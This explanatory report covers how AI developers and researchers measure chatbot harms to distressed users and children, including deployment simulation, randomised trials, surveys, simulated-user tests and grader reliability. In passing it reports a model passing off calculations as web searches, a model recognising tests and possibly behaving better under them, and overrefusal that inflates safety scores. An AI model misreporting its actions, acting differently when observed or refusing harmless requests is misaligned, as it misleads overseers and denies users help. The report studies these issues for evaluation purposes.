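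In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 types of bad behaviour, including unsafe responses about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7.

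The simulation was better at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. Where the rate of disallowed content changed by at least half, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's difficult test prompts. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than simply assuming that the new model would fail as often as the last one, and it was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories, partly because many rates had barely changed. Its worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, though the behavior it predicted, passing off calculations as web searches, was not a danger to users.

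This method cannot reliably detect very rare failures. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) calculate in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that, in a sample of 100,000 conversations, a failure has to occur at a rate of about 0.003 percent, or 3 in 100,000, to have a 95 percent chance of appearing even once. OpenAI uses larger samples but still does not expect to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A reply that helps someone plan a suicide could be rarer than that and still matter enormously, so the company also continues to use adversarial tests.

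A simulation also replaces only one reply. If a new model tends to draw a lonely user in over many exchanges, the simulation will miss this, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies. In early experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful gain in accuracy from simulating several exchanges, but those experiments covered its general list of failures, so they are weak evidence about harms that build up slowly.

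OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the method to GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model at its release in July 2026. OpenAI replayed conversations from the previous model, GPT-5.5, once with each model, so that any flaws in the simulation would affect both. It predicted that disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent of replies, that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent, and that every other category would stay about the same.

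OpenAI judged that the increase in sexual content did not change the model's overall risk. The company used a lenient threshold for statistical significance and did not correct either result for the number of categories it tested. At that threshold, a developer who compared ten categories in which nothing had changed would expect one to show a significant difference by chance. Both changes are therefore plausible but uncertain.

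The card also reports a median error of 1.2 times, which OpenAI obtained by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the result with what GPT-5.5 had done. This shows that the simulation reproduces a known model well, but it does not measure how accurately OpenAI forecast the behavior of a new one. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its methods.

The 0.02 percent is a share of all replies, most of which have nothing to do with mental health. A more useful figure would be how often the model fails a user in distress. Dividing the 0.02 percent by the 2025 estimates does not give that rate, evidently because the two numbers are based on different definitions. In those estimates, only 0.01 percent of messages showed possible psychosis or mania, so the division would imply more failures than there were cases.

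Outsiders can try a rougher version of the method. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to share their chats. The resulting failure rates were, on average, within about a factor of three of the real ones, which is close enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones. However, two-thirds of the conversations contained at most two user messages, and people who know their chats will become public may hold back on sensitive subjects.

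OpenAI has not kept up this kind of forecast for ChatGPT. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), it used deployment simulation only for its employees' coding work. The model safety section of its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) likewise has difficult tests but no forecast of disallowed content.

### Who and what the logs leave out

OpenAI's simulations use only conversations from people who let the company train on their data. Williams and colleagues also left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. Some of these exclusions could matter a great deal for vulnerable users. A person who wants to talk about suicide may choose a Temporary Chat because it feels more private, and a teenager with an eating disorder may upload a photograph. Nobody outside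 the company can tell whether the excluded conversations are riskier than the included ones.

Harms to children are even harder to count. Anthropic describes its results as adult usage, but a 15-year-old who lied about their age would be counted as an adult. OpenAI allows teenage users but did not break down its October 2025 estimates by age. It tests how its models treat users under 18, but those tests use some of the hardest cases it can find, and OpenAI warns against reading the scores as estimates of how often failures occur in typical use. The public can therefore learn whether a new model handles difficult conversations with teenagers better than the last one, but not how often teenagers receive harmful replies.

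Conversation logs also don't show what happens after a user leaves. A person who writes about suicide and never returns may have found help, switched to another chatbot or died, and the log would look the same in each case. In the guidance study, 22 percent of people mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals, but Anthropic could not tell whether Claude had changed anyone's decision. The company has proposed interviewing people after they receive guidance to find out what they did next.

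## Studies with users, including children

Surveys and interviews can fill in what conversation logs leave out, such as why people use a chatbot, how they feel afterwards and whether they saw their friends that evening. To find out whether a chatbot causes a change, researchers can run a randomised trial, in which they assign participants to different versions at random. The groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the product.

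OpenAI's research on ChatGPT's voice mode shows why random assignment matters. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran classifiers over 398,707 conversations and found that most signs of emotion appeared 3 to 10 times as often in spoken conversations as in typed ones. But when they randomly assigned people to use voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice users were more emotional. The difference in the first analysis apparently arose because people who wanted emotional conversations chose voice.

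### The four-week trial

That trial was a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, describe it in full. They gave adults in the United States a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 people who finished had an average age of 40. Chance had placed each of them in one of nine groups, which combined three formats with three kinds of conversation:

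- Format: text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive.
- Conversation: a personal question each day (such as what the user was most grateful for), a non-personal one (such as how historical events shaped technology), or any topic the user liked.

The researchers used standard questionnaires to measure loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Emotional dependence covers distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, so it is close to what OpenAI calls emotional reliance. Problematic use means compulsive use that disrupts other parts of life.

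| Outcome (scale) | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text | Personal topics, compared with free choice | Heavier daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising (0–5) | None reported | +0.03 (not significant) | None reported | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

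All these effects are small. Loneliness scores at the start had a standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ) of 0.77 points, so a change of 0.04 points is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The largest difference between groups, 0.11 points of emotional dependence, is about a seventh of a standard deviation.

The first three columns of numbers compare randomly assigned groups, so it is reasonable to read the differences as causal. But the researchers adjusted these figures for the time people spent chatting, which the format affected. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text. If a voice leads people to chat longer and chatting longer does harm, the adjustment hides part of the voice's effect. The advantages of voice also faded among people who used it more, and at longer use, people with the neutral voice socialised less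 and had more problematic use than people with text.

The last column shows the difference associated with one standard deviation more daily use. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to chat. Heavy use may make people lonelier, lonely people may chat more, or something else, such as a breakup, may cause both. Phang and colleagues found some support for the second explanation, since people who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Heavier use was more strongly associated with a decline in socialising during the study (−0.22), but the trial cannot show which caused which.

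The study also cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better than not using it, because every group had a chatbot. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

The trial also kept only 981 of the 2,539 people it enrolled, partly because the researchers excluded anyone who skipped too many tasks or used the wrong format. If people who disliked their version were more likely to leave, the remaining groups were no longer purely random. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so the results leave out any attachment that formed in the first few days.

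### The small group of heavy users

For the companion analysis, Phang and colleagues studied more than 3 million real conversations. They compared "power users", who had been among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day, with a random sample of the mode's users. They used classifiers to detect 25 signs, including loneliness, affection and pet names, and no person read the conversations.

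The researchers followed about 6,000 power users over three months. Even among these users, most almost never showed a given sign, but some in the top tenth showed it in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide these people almost completely. Most power users changed little, while small numbers became more emotional or less emotional. The researchers could not tell from the logs whether the model or events in the users' lives had caused these changes.

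OpenAI also received 4,076 replies to a short survey. A minority of users considered ChatGPT a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to. The researchers could match survey answers to conversations for about 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed more affection and sought more support in their chats, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real.

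### Taking the chatbot away

A later trial made a comparison that the 2025 work lacked, between people who stopped using AI assistants for 14 days and people who stopped for one day. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 adult ChatGPT users to stop, and a browser extension blocked 36 services. Those who stopped for 14 days became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the study ended. They also saw more people in person. Their mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

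Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, not companionship. Some of those who stopped using it said they had begun asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. A chatbot may therefore reduce contact with other people even if it never acts like a friend. Classifiers that look for emotional language would not detect this effect.

The result is not conclusive. Participants knew which group they were in and may have expected a break from AI to do them good. Those who stopped for two weeks could earn $80 for complying, while the others could earn less than $6, and a larger share of those who stopped completed the final survey (86 percent against 74 percent). People who had held an account for longer benefited more from stopping, but people who normally used ChatGPT for longer each day did not, which is a reason for caution about blaming daily use for the loneliness in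 the 2025 trial.

Giving people a chatbot may not have the opposite effect of taking one away. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers asked people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games daily for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. A trial of that size could easily miss an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

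### What young people report

All of these trials studied adults, and most of the evidence on children comes from surveys. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a census of AI use by American children from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, found that 67 percent of 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI chatbots. Among those aged 9 to 12, who are below ChatGPT's minimum age, the figure was 58 percent.

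The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children online in March 2026. It invited them through their parents, who belonged to a panel that SSRS recruits mainly from randomly chosen addresses. SSRS weighted the answers to match the population. The margin of error is 3.8 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for each age group.

Of the children who had used chatbots, 17 percent said one had shown or told them something that "wasn't OK" or wasn't meant for someone their age. Only a third of these children had told a trusted adult the last time it happened. The survey may miss some cases because parents had to agree to it and may have been in the room, and because a child may not recognise a harmful reply, particularly a flattering one.

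The census also found that 54 percent of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used it less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media notes that lonely children may turn to AI, or that AI may displace healthier ways of coping. It plans to survey new groups of children in later years, which will show trends but not whether a child was lonely before using AI daily.

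Results also depend on the wording of questions. In the census, 37 percent of children who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or about 32 percent of all children surveyed. *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center report (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), found that 12 percent of US teenagers had got emotional support from chatbots. The surveys covered different age groups, but the wording also matters because a teenager can ask a chatbot about an argument with a friend without thinking of the answer as emotional support.

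Surveys can also show why young people use chatbots. Vilcarino (2026), in *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics*, reports on an annual survey in which many young people said they asked chatbots for guidance after confusing or harmful experiences online, including sexual ones. Blocking every conversation about such experiences could turn these children away.

### Studies by AI developers

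Google has supported large surveys of teenagers. For *The Future Report* (2025), the youth agency Livity combined focus groups with a survey of more than 7,000 people aged 13 to 18 in seven European countries. Google's *What 7,000 teens in Europe told us about the future of technology* reports that 40 percent of respondents used AI tools daily or almost daily. A similar project covered more than 6,000 teenagers in the UK. Google emphasises in *Read The Future Report, our research elevating teen voices across the UK* that 76 percent regularly consider whether information is trustworthy. This measures teenagers' confidence more than their skill. In the American census, only 35 percent of children rejected the claim that AI can tell true statements from false ones.

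Google has also run one of the few developer experiments with minors. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) tested a tutoring model with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. When a pupil got a maths question wrong, the platform gave them a written hint, a chat with a human tutor or a chat with the model. A human tutor read every message the model drafted and could edit or replace it before the pupil saw it.

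Tutors approved 74 percent of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. When they later reviewed their edits, they found no harmful content and five factual errors. Pupils helped by the supervised model then solved 66 percent of first questions on the next topic, compared with 61 percent after human tutoring and 56 percent after hints. The true difference between the model and the human tutors could plausibly be zero.

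The tutors' edits are more informative about how teenagers react to a chatbot. The most common reason for an edit, in 44 percent of cases, was that the model kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. Tutors also removed emojis, which one tutor said pupils found fake. A review that looked only for dangerous content would have missed both problems. However, only 27 pupils answered the final survey, and the trial covered maths lessons, so it provides little evidence of how the model would treat a distressed teenager at night with no tutor present.

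OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a much larger study in Estonia, run with the University of Tartu and Stanford University, that covers nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. The researchers are measuring memory, motivation and persistence, among other things, which could show whether students come to rely on AI to think for them. The study is a randomised trial that combines students' own chat logs with standardised measures, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. ARY News' *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* reported that the first findings were due later in 2026.

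Researchers can also study children's use without enrolling children. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) used a language model to write conversations between children and a chatbot, and four parents helped check that the conversations were realistic. Another 24 parents then judged 12 of the conversations. They worried about exchanges that existing controls did not cover, and wanted to see and adjust individual conversations according to the child's age. Their answers are useful for designing controls, but parents can only guess how their children would react.

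### Why experiments rarely enrol minors

OpenAI's September 2026 call for research on 13- to 17-year-olds sets out what such a study involves. In OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), the company requires applicants who want to work with minors to explain:

- which ethics board will review the study
- how they will obtain informed consent, including from parents where appropriate, and the young person's own assent
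- how they will protect privacy and data, and whether they will collect sensitive information
- how they will respond if a participant discloses harm or imminent danger
- what expertise they have in child development, clinical work or safeguarding

Assent means that the child, as well as the parent, agrees to take part after an explanation suited to the child's age. Asking parents for consent protects children but also affects who takes part. A teenager who hides their chatbot use, or who talks to a chatbot because of problems at home, is unlikely to bring a consent form to a parent, so the study may miss some of the people it is most important to include.

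An independent ethics board weighs the risks to participants against what researchers could learn from the study. It would be hard to justify giving a 14-year-old a more emotionally engaging chatbot just to see whether they become dependent on it, as the 2025 trial did with adults. To reduce the risk, Google had a tutor check each message in its trial, but this made the product it tested safer than the ones most children use.

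Protecting participants' privacy can conflict with the duty to act when they are in danger. If a child tells a chatbot during a study that someone is abusing them, the researchers need to know before they analyze the data. Someone has to monitor the conversations, and the child should know this from the start, which may affect what they type. The companion chatbot trial avoided this effect by asking participants to share their conversations only at the end. Phang and colleagues protected privacy by letting only classifiers read ChatGPT users' conversations. With children, either approach could leave a call for help unanswered.

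### What a long study of teenagers would need

The results from adults may not carry over to teenagers, whose friendships and habits are still forming. Fang and colleagues found that older participants were slightly more likely to become emotionally dependent, but that trend among adults is no basis for predicting how a 14-year-old would respond. Even the heaviest user in the trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides almost no evidence about teenagers who chat for hours.

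Self-reported outcomes may also be inaccurate. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' trial, people in the 14-day group said they were using AI much less than the others. Usage data from the 326 participants who shared it showed no significant difference between the groups. People may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and their reports of loneliness could be wrong for the same reasons. A study of teenagers would be stronger if it also used chat logs, school attendance records and reports from parents and teachers.

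Such a study would need a comparison group and would have to follow the same teenagers for years, ideally starting before they use chatbots heavily. Researchers could randomly assign protections, such as reminders to take a break or a less friendly tone. This is easier to defend than randomly assigning greater exposure. They would also have to record which models each teenager used, because companies replace their models several times a year.

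Keeping participants in a long-term study would be difficult. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached only 439 of them about a year later. At that rate, researchers would need to recruit about 2,700 teenagers to have 1,000 left after one year. Among those reached, people who still had a chatbot companion tended to have lower wellbeing, but those who dropped out may have fared better or worse. Smaller follow-ups are possible. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) returned to 114 adults a year after a five-week chatbot experiment to look for predictors of problematic use, but that is too few to compare many kinds of people.

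Even a study of 1,000 teenagers would be too small to examine the rarest harms. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week. At that rate, researchers would expect one or two cases a week among the 1,000. A long study is better suited to measuring gradual changes in friendship, sleep or schoolwork.

Time is also a constraint. OpenAI planned to choose its grantees by mid-November 2026 and wants a progress update, with early findings where appropriate, in the first quarter of 2027. If a study began then with 13-year-olds, they would not turn 17 until about 2031, so the researchers would have to publish results along the way for developers to apply them to products that still exist.

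## Testing how models respond to people in distress

Developers have to decide whether to release a new model long before a study of its users could finish, so they test it on conversations in which someone is in distress and check the replies against their own rules. The simplest tests use a single message. More realistic ones use actual conversations, or have another model play the distressed person for many exchanges.

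### Single prompts

In a single-prompt test, the model sees one message with no history and writes one reply. Anthropic created its own prompts about suicide and self-harm. Some are clearly concerning, such as a request for methods from a user in crisis. Others are harmless, such as a question about prevention research, and the rest are ambiguous, such as a request for fiction or an indirect expression of distress.

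In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of clearly risky requests, Sonnet 4.5 to 98.7 percent and Haiku 4.5 to 99.3 percent. None of the models refused more than 0.075 percent of harmless requests.

Single-prompt tests are easy to run in large numbers, and they catch blatant failures, such as a model that describes a method of self-harm when someone asks for one. But they no longer separate good models from mediocre ones. Opus 4.1 scored 97.2 percent, almost as high as its successors, but did far worse than they did in longer conversations. Single-prompt tests also miss failures that depend on something the user said earlier.

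### Hard cases from real use

OpenAI bases its main tests, called Production Benchmarks, on examples from ChatGPT traffic that its existing models handled poorly. An AI grader checks the model's final reply in each case. The score, called not_unsafe, is the share of replies that do not break OpenAI's safety policy.

In October 2025 OpenAI compared an updated GPT-5 with the August version using automated tests of this difficulty, with more than 1,000 conversations in each of three areas. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately reviewed more than 1,800 responses in all to compare the updated model with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated how the update changed responses in real traffic.

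| Area | Automated score, August to October | Fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Estimated fall in non-compliant responses in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% to 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 42% | About 80% |

All three methods showed an improvement, which is good evidence that it was real, but its size is less certain. The automated scores imply that failures related to psychosis and mania fell by almost 90 percent, from 73 in every 100 conversations to 8, while clinicians saw a fall of 39 percent. The two comparisons used different baseline models, GPT-4o and the August GPT-5, so the gap may reflect differences between those models, lenient AI graders, or both.

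OpenAI's choice of cases also favours the new model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the tests for mental health and emotional reliance were new and built around cases where existing models fell short. A different model with just as many weaknesses would probably do better on these tests, because some of its weaknesses would lie elsewhere. The gains were smaller on the self-harm tests, which already existed. For example, the score for self-harm instructions rose from 80.5 to 89 percent.

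A model can score low on hard cases and still rarely fail ordinary users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that 2.3 percent of the model's messages broke the rules in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm. When OpenAI had the model write replies in a representative sample of real conversations, most of which had nothing to do with self-harm, the figure was 0.0027 percent, about 850 times lower.

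Hard cases use more realistic language than invented prompts and can include a long history. Their main weakness is that the conversation is fixed. The test ends after the model writes one reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded or whether the model would have given in when pressed. Because the cases come from the failures of earlier models, they may also miss new problems.

### Taking over a conversation midway

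Anthropic also tests whether a model can rescue a conversation that has already gone wrong. Using a technique called prefilling, it has a new model continue real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users shared through a feedback button. The new model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them, so changing course is harder.

On this test, Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 36 percent for Opus 4.1. A model that notices it has been deepening someone's despair and changes its approach could prevent serious harm, but a single prompt cannot test that ability.

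Older models wrote the first part of each conversation and sometimes handled it badly, so the result indicates how well a new model recovers from another model's mistakes. It gives little evidence of how often the new model would make those mistakes itself. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses a random sample, but Anthropic's conversations come only from people who chose to send feedback, and someone in acute crisis may be unlikely to do that.

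### Simulated users

Developers use simulated users to see how a conversation develops. A simulated user reads each reply before writing its next message, so a reassuring reply may calm the simulated person and a careless one may lead to a more dangerous request. OpenAI introduced such tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm before it launched GPT-5.3 Instant, partly because models were scoring close to the maximum on some of its earlier tests. OpenAI designs the simulated users to push the model towards mistakes.

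The table shows the share of messages that complied with OpenAI's policies. The first three rows come from the July 2026 system card and the last two from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update for ChatGPT.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |
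| GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |

Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 Thinking in all three areas, and the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol returned to the earlier level only in mental health. When Sol replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT in August, it scored lower than that model on self-harm by a statistically significant margin. A developer that tested only with fixed conversations would have missed this difference, because the two models had almost identical self-harm scores (93.7 and 93.4 percent) on the hard cases from real use.

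OpenAI released the model anyway. It had also tested the model on live traffic and found no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. OpenAI made the same promise in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), after a smaller, statistically insignificant drop in the emotional reliance score.

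The live result is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that nothing got worse. If only about 3 in 100,000 replies break the self-harm rules, a threefold increase would raise that to only about 9 in 100,000, and a short trial could easily miss it. The simulated users may also behave in ways that real people rarely do. In September, OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the new GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol on the simulated-user tests, so there was no clear sign that the self-harm score had recovered.

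Anthropic tests longer conversations to check whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids refusing too much or revealing too much. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of scenarios about suicide and self-harm, Sonnet 4.5 in 78 percent and Opus 4.1 in 56 percent. It said the newer models did better partly because they could acknowledge a user's beliefs with empathy and without reinforcing them.

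Claude's progress has also been uneven. Anthropic found some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with them by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives before each conversation in Anthropic's own app. In its system card for the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported mixed results on its standard safety tests, which cover user wellbeing among other subjects. The model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

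A simulated user is a model's imitation of a distressed person, so it may state its feelings more clearly than a real person would, or give up too soon. It also can't show whether a real person would stop eating, lose sleep or come back three weeks later in a worse state. The tested model may also recognise that the situation is artificial. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.75 percent in the original traffic. Coding is very different from a conversation about suicide, but a model that recognised a test could behave better in it than it does with real users.

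### Counting replies or conversations

OpenAI's simulated-user score is the share of messages that comply, while Anthropic's score for longer conversations is the share of scenarios that Claude handled appropriately. The same behaviour can therefore produce very different scores.

Suppose that each reply complies 97 percent of the time and that failures are independent of one another. The chance that all 20 replies in a conversation comply is

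0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

Only about 54 percent of the conversations would be free of failures, although the score per message is 97 percent.

Failures within a conversation are probably not independent, because a model that has gone along with a user's plan tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies. If a test has 100 conversations of 20 replies each and the model fails in 60 of the 2,000 replies, its score per message is 97 percent. Those failures could fill three conversations and leave 97 without any, or they could occur in 60 different conversations and leave only 40. A developer therefore needs to publish both the score per message and the share of conversations without a failure.

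The August result for GPT-5.6 Sol looks more serious over whole conversations. The self-harm score fell by less than seven points, but the share of messages that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3 to 9.9 percent. If each reply failed independently of the others, the share of 20-reply conversations with no violations would have dropped from 51 to 12 percent. OpenAI does not report how long its test conversations were or what share had no violations, so the actual drop could be much smaller.

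Anthropic's 86 percent also doesn't show that Claude was less safe than a ChatGPT model with a score in the nineties. If a conversation has ten replies and failures are independent, 86 percent per conversation is equivalent to about 98.5 percent per reply. The companies use different scenarios and rules, so even the converted figures are not comparable.

Neither method accounts for how bad a failure is. One message that explains how to die matters more than several that are slightly too affectionate, but a per-message score counts each message as one violation.

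### Risk that emerges over time

In some of the hardest cases, the warning signs are spread across messages that each have an innocent explanation. A user might mention giving away a pet, later say that their family will be better off soon, and then ask which common medicines are dangerous together. Combined, these messages suggest a suicide plan.

In May 2026, OpenAI described training ChatGPT to recognise such patterns in conversations about suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In tests that simulated high-risk situations, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others.

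OpenAI did not publish the starting scores, so these gains are hard to interpret. If they are relative, an improvement of 50 percent could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent, which would still leave a very unreliable model, or from 60 to 90 percent. The gain for harm to others may be smaller just because the model started with a higher score, since a model that already responds safely 86 percent of the time cannot improve by much more than 16 percent.

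Warning signs may also be spread across separate chats. If the user asked the question about medicines in a new conversation, ChatGPT would normally treat it as harmless. To connect the question to the earlier chat, ChatGPT uses short, temporary notes that OpenAI calls safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these notes, and OpenAI keeps them separate from ChatGPT's general memory and personalisation. If a note is relevant to a serious concern in a later chat, ChatGPT can try to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or suggest something safer.

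Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider it. In tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the summaries.

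OpenAI also had the notes rated in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If the raters used whole numbers from 1 to 5, between about one in six and two in three notes scored below 5 for accuracy. Some of those faults may be trivial, but a note that wrongly recorded a suicide plan could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary question as an emergency, and the user might not understand why.

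For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested conversations in which typically no single message reveals the danger, both with and without this added context. The model improved significantly on all of these tests. The gains without the added context matter because some users will have no note on file, such as a person in crisis the first time they open the app.

### Who judges the replies

Clinicians often disagree when they judge replies to people in distress, even though they are the obvious people to do it. In OpenAI's 2025 review, they agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time, and some of that agreement would have occurred by chance.

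Imagine that two clinicians each rate the same 100 responses, and that each finds 80 acceptable and 20 unacceptable.

| | Second clinician: acceptable | Second clinician: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician: acceptable | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| First clinician: unacceptable | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 74 responses. But if both had handed out their labels at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

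kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.74 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It is so low because, as the table shows, the second clinician rejected only 7 of the 20 responses that the first rejected. If each clinician had rejected half of the responses, chance agreement would have been 50 percent, and the same 74 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.48.

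OpenAI describes the reliability of its clinicians as "fair" but does not publish a kappa or the share of responses they rejected. Its range of 71 to 77 percent could therefore reflect anything from weak to moderate agreement.

The clinicians' disagreement does not undermine the finding that the October model was better than GPT-4o. If they did not know which model had written which response, their disagreements would tend to hide a difference between the models rather than create one. The disagreement is a bigger problem for scores close to 100 percent. A model can follow OpenAI's rules in 97 percent of hard cases while individual clinicians object to many more than 3 percent of its replies.

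Human review is too slow for hundreds of thousands of replies, so AI graders do most of the scoring. To check a grader, developers have experts label a sample of replies, including borderline ones, and have the grader label the same sample. Overall agreement can be misleading. If 5 replies in 100 are harmful, a grader that approves everything will agree with the experts 95 percent of the time but miss every harmful reply. Developers therefore need to measure what share of the replies the grader flags are harmful (precision) and what share of the harmful replies it catches (recall). They also need to measure how well the experts agree with one another.

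In the audit of nine chatbots, for example, the grader agreed with the clinicians only about as much as they agreed with each other, and they often disagreed.

In its announcement of the October results, OpenAI does not report how often its graders and clinicians agreed about the same response. For a separate test of gender stereotypes, OpenAI names GPT-4o as the grading model and reports that its ratings were consistent with people's. It could publish the same information about its tests for distress. Anthropic has people spot-check the model that judges its simulated conversations about sycophancy and delusions, but does not report how often they agree with the model.

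### Anthropic's criteria for a sound test

In August 2026 Anthropic offered $5 million in grants for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. It hopes that funding outside tests will bring more clinicians, psychologists and research-methods specialists into the field. It also published its advice to applicants, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a useful standard for judging AI developers' own tests.

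Anthropic advises researchers to first define precisely what the test measures and what counts as a pass, then to measure two opposite failures, harmful replies and overrefusal. A test that counted only harmful replies would give a perfect score to a model that answered every message with a helpline number, even though that model would be useless to a nurse, a novelist or a grieving parent.

Anthropic's single-prompt tests include harmless requests, so they can measure needless refusals as well as harmful replies. OpenAI's simulated-user metric, not_unsafe, counts only violations. Across its safety tests as a whole, however, OpenAI reported both measures for GPT-6 Astra, which handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgmental warnings. OpenAI cautioned that some of the smaller GPT-6 Luna's high scores for resisting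 manipulation may reflect a broader tendency to refuse, which a measure of harmful replies alone would not have shown.

Anthropic also wants tests to resemble real use, with conversations in which the risk escalates or the context shifts. Simulated users come closest to this, though researchers should explain how they differ from real people and compare them with real usage where possible. OpenAI's live trials begin to make that comparison, but until the company can explain why their results differ from those of its simulations, it is unclear which is the better guide.

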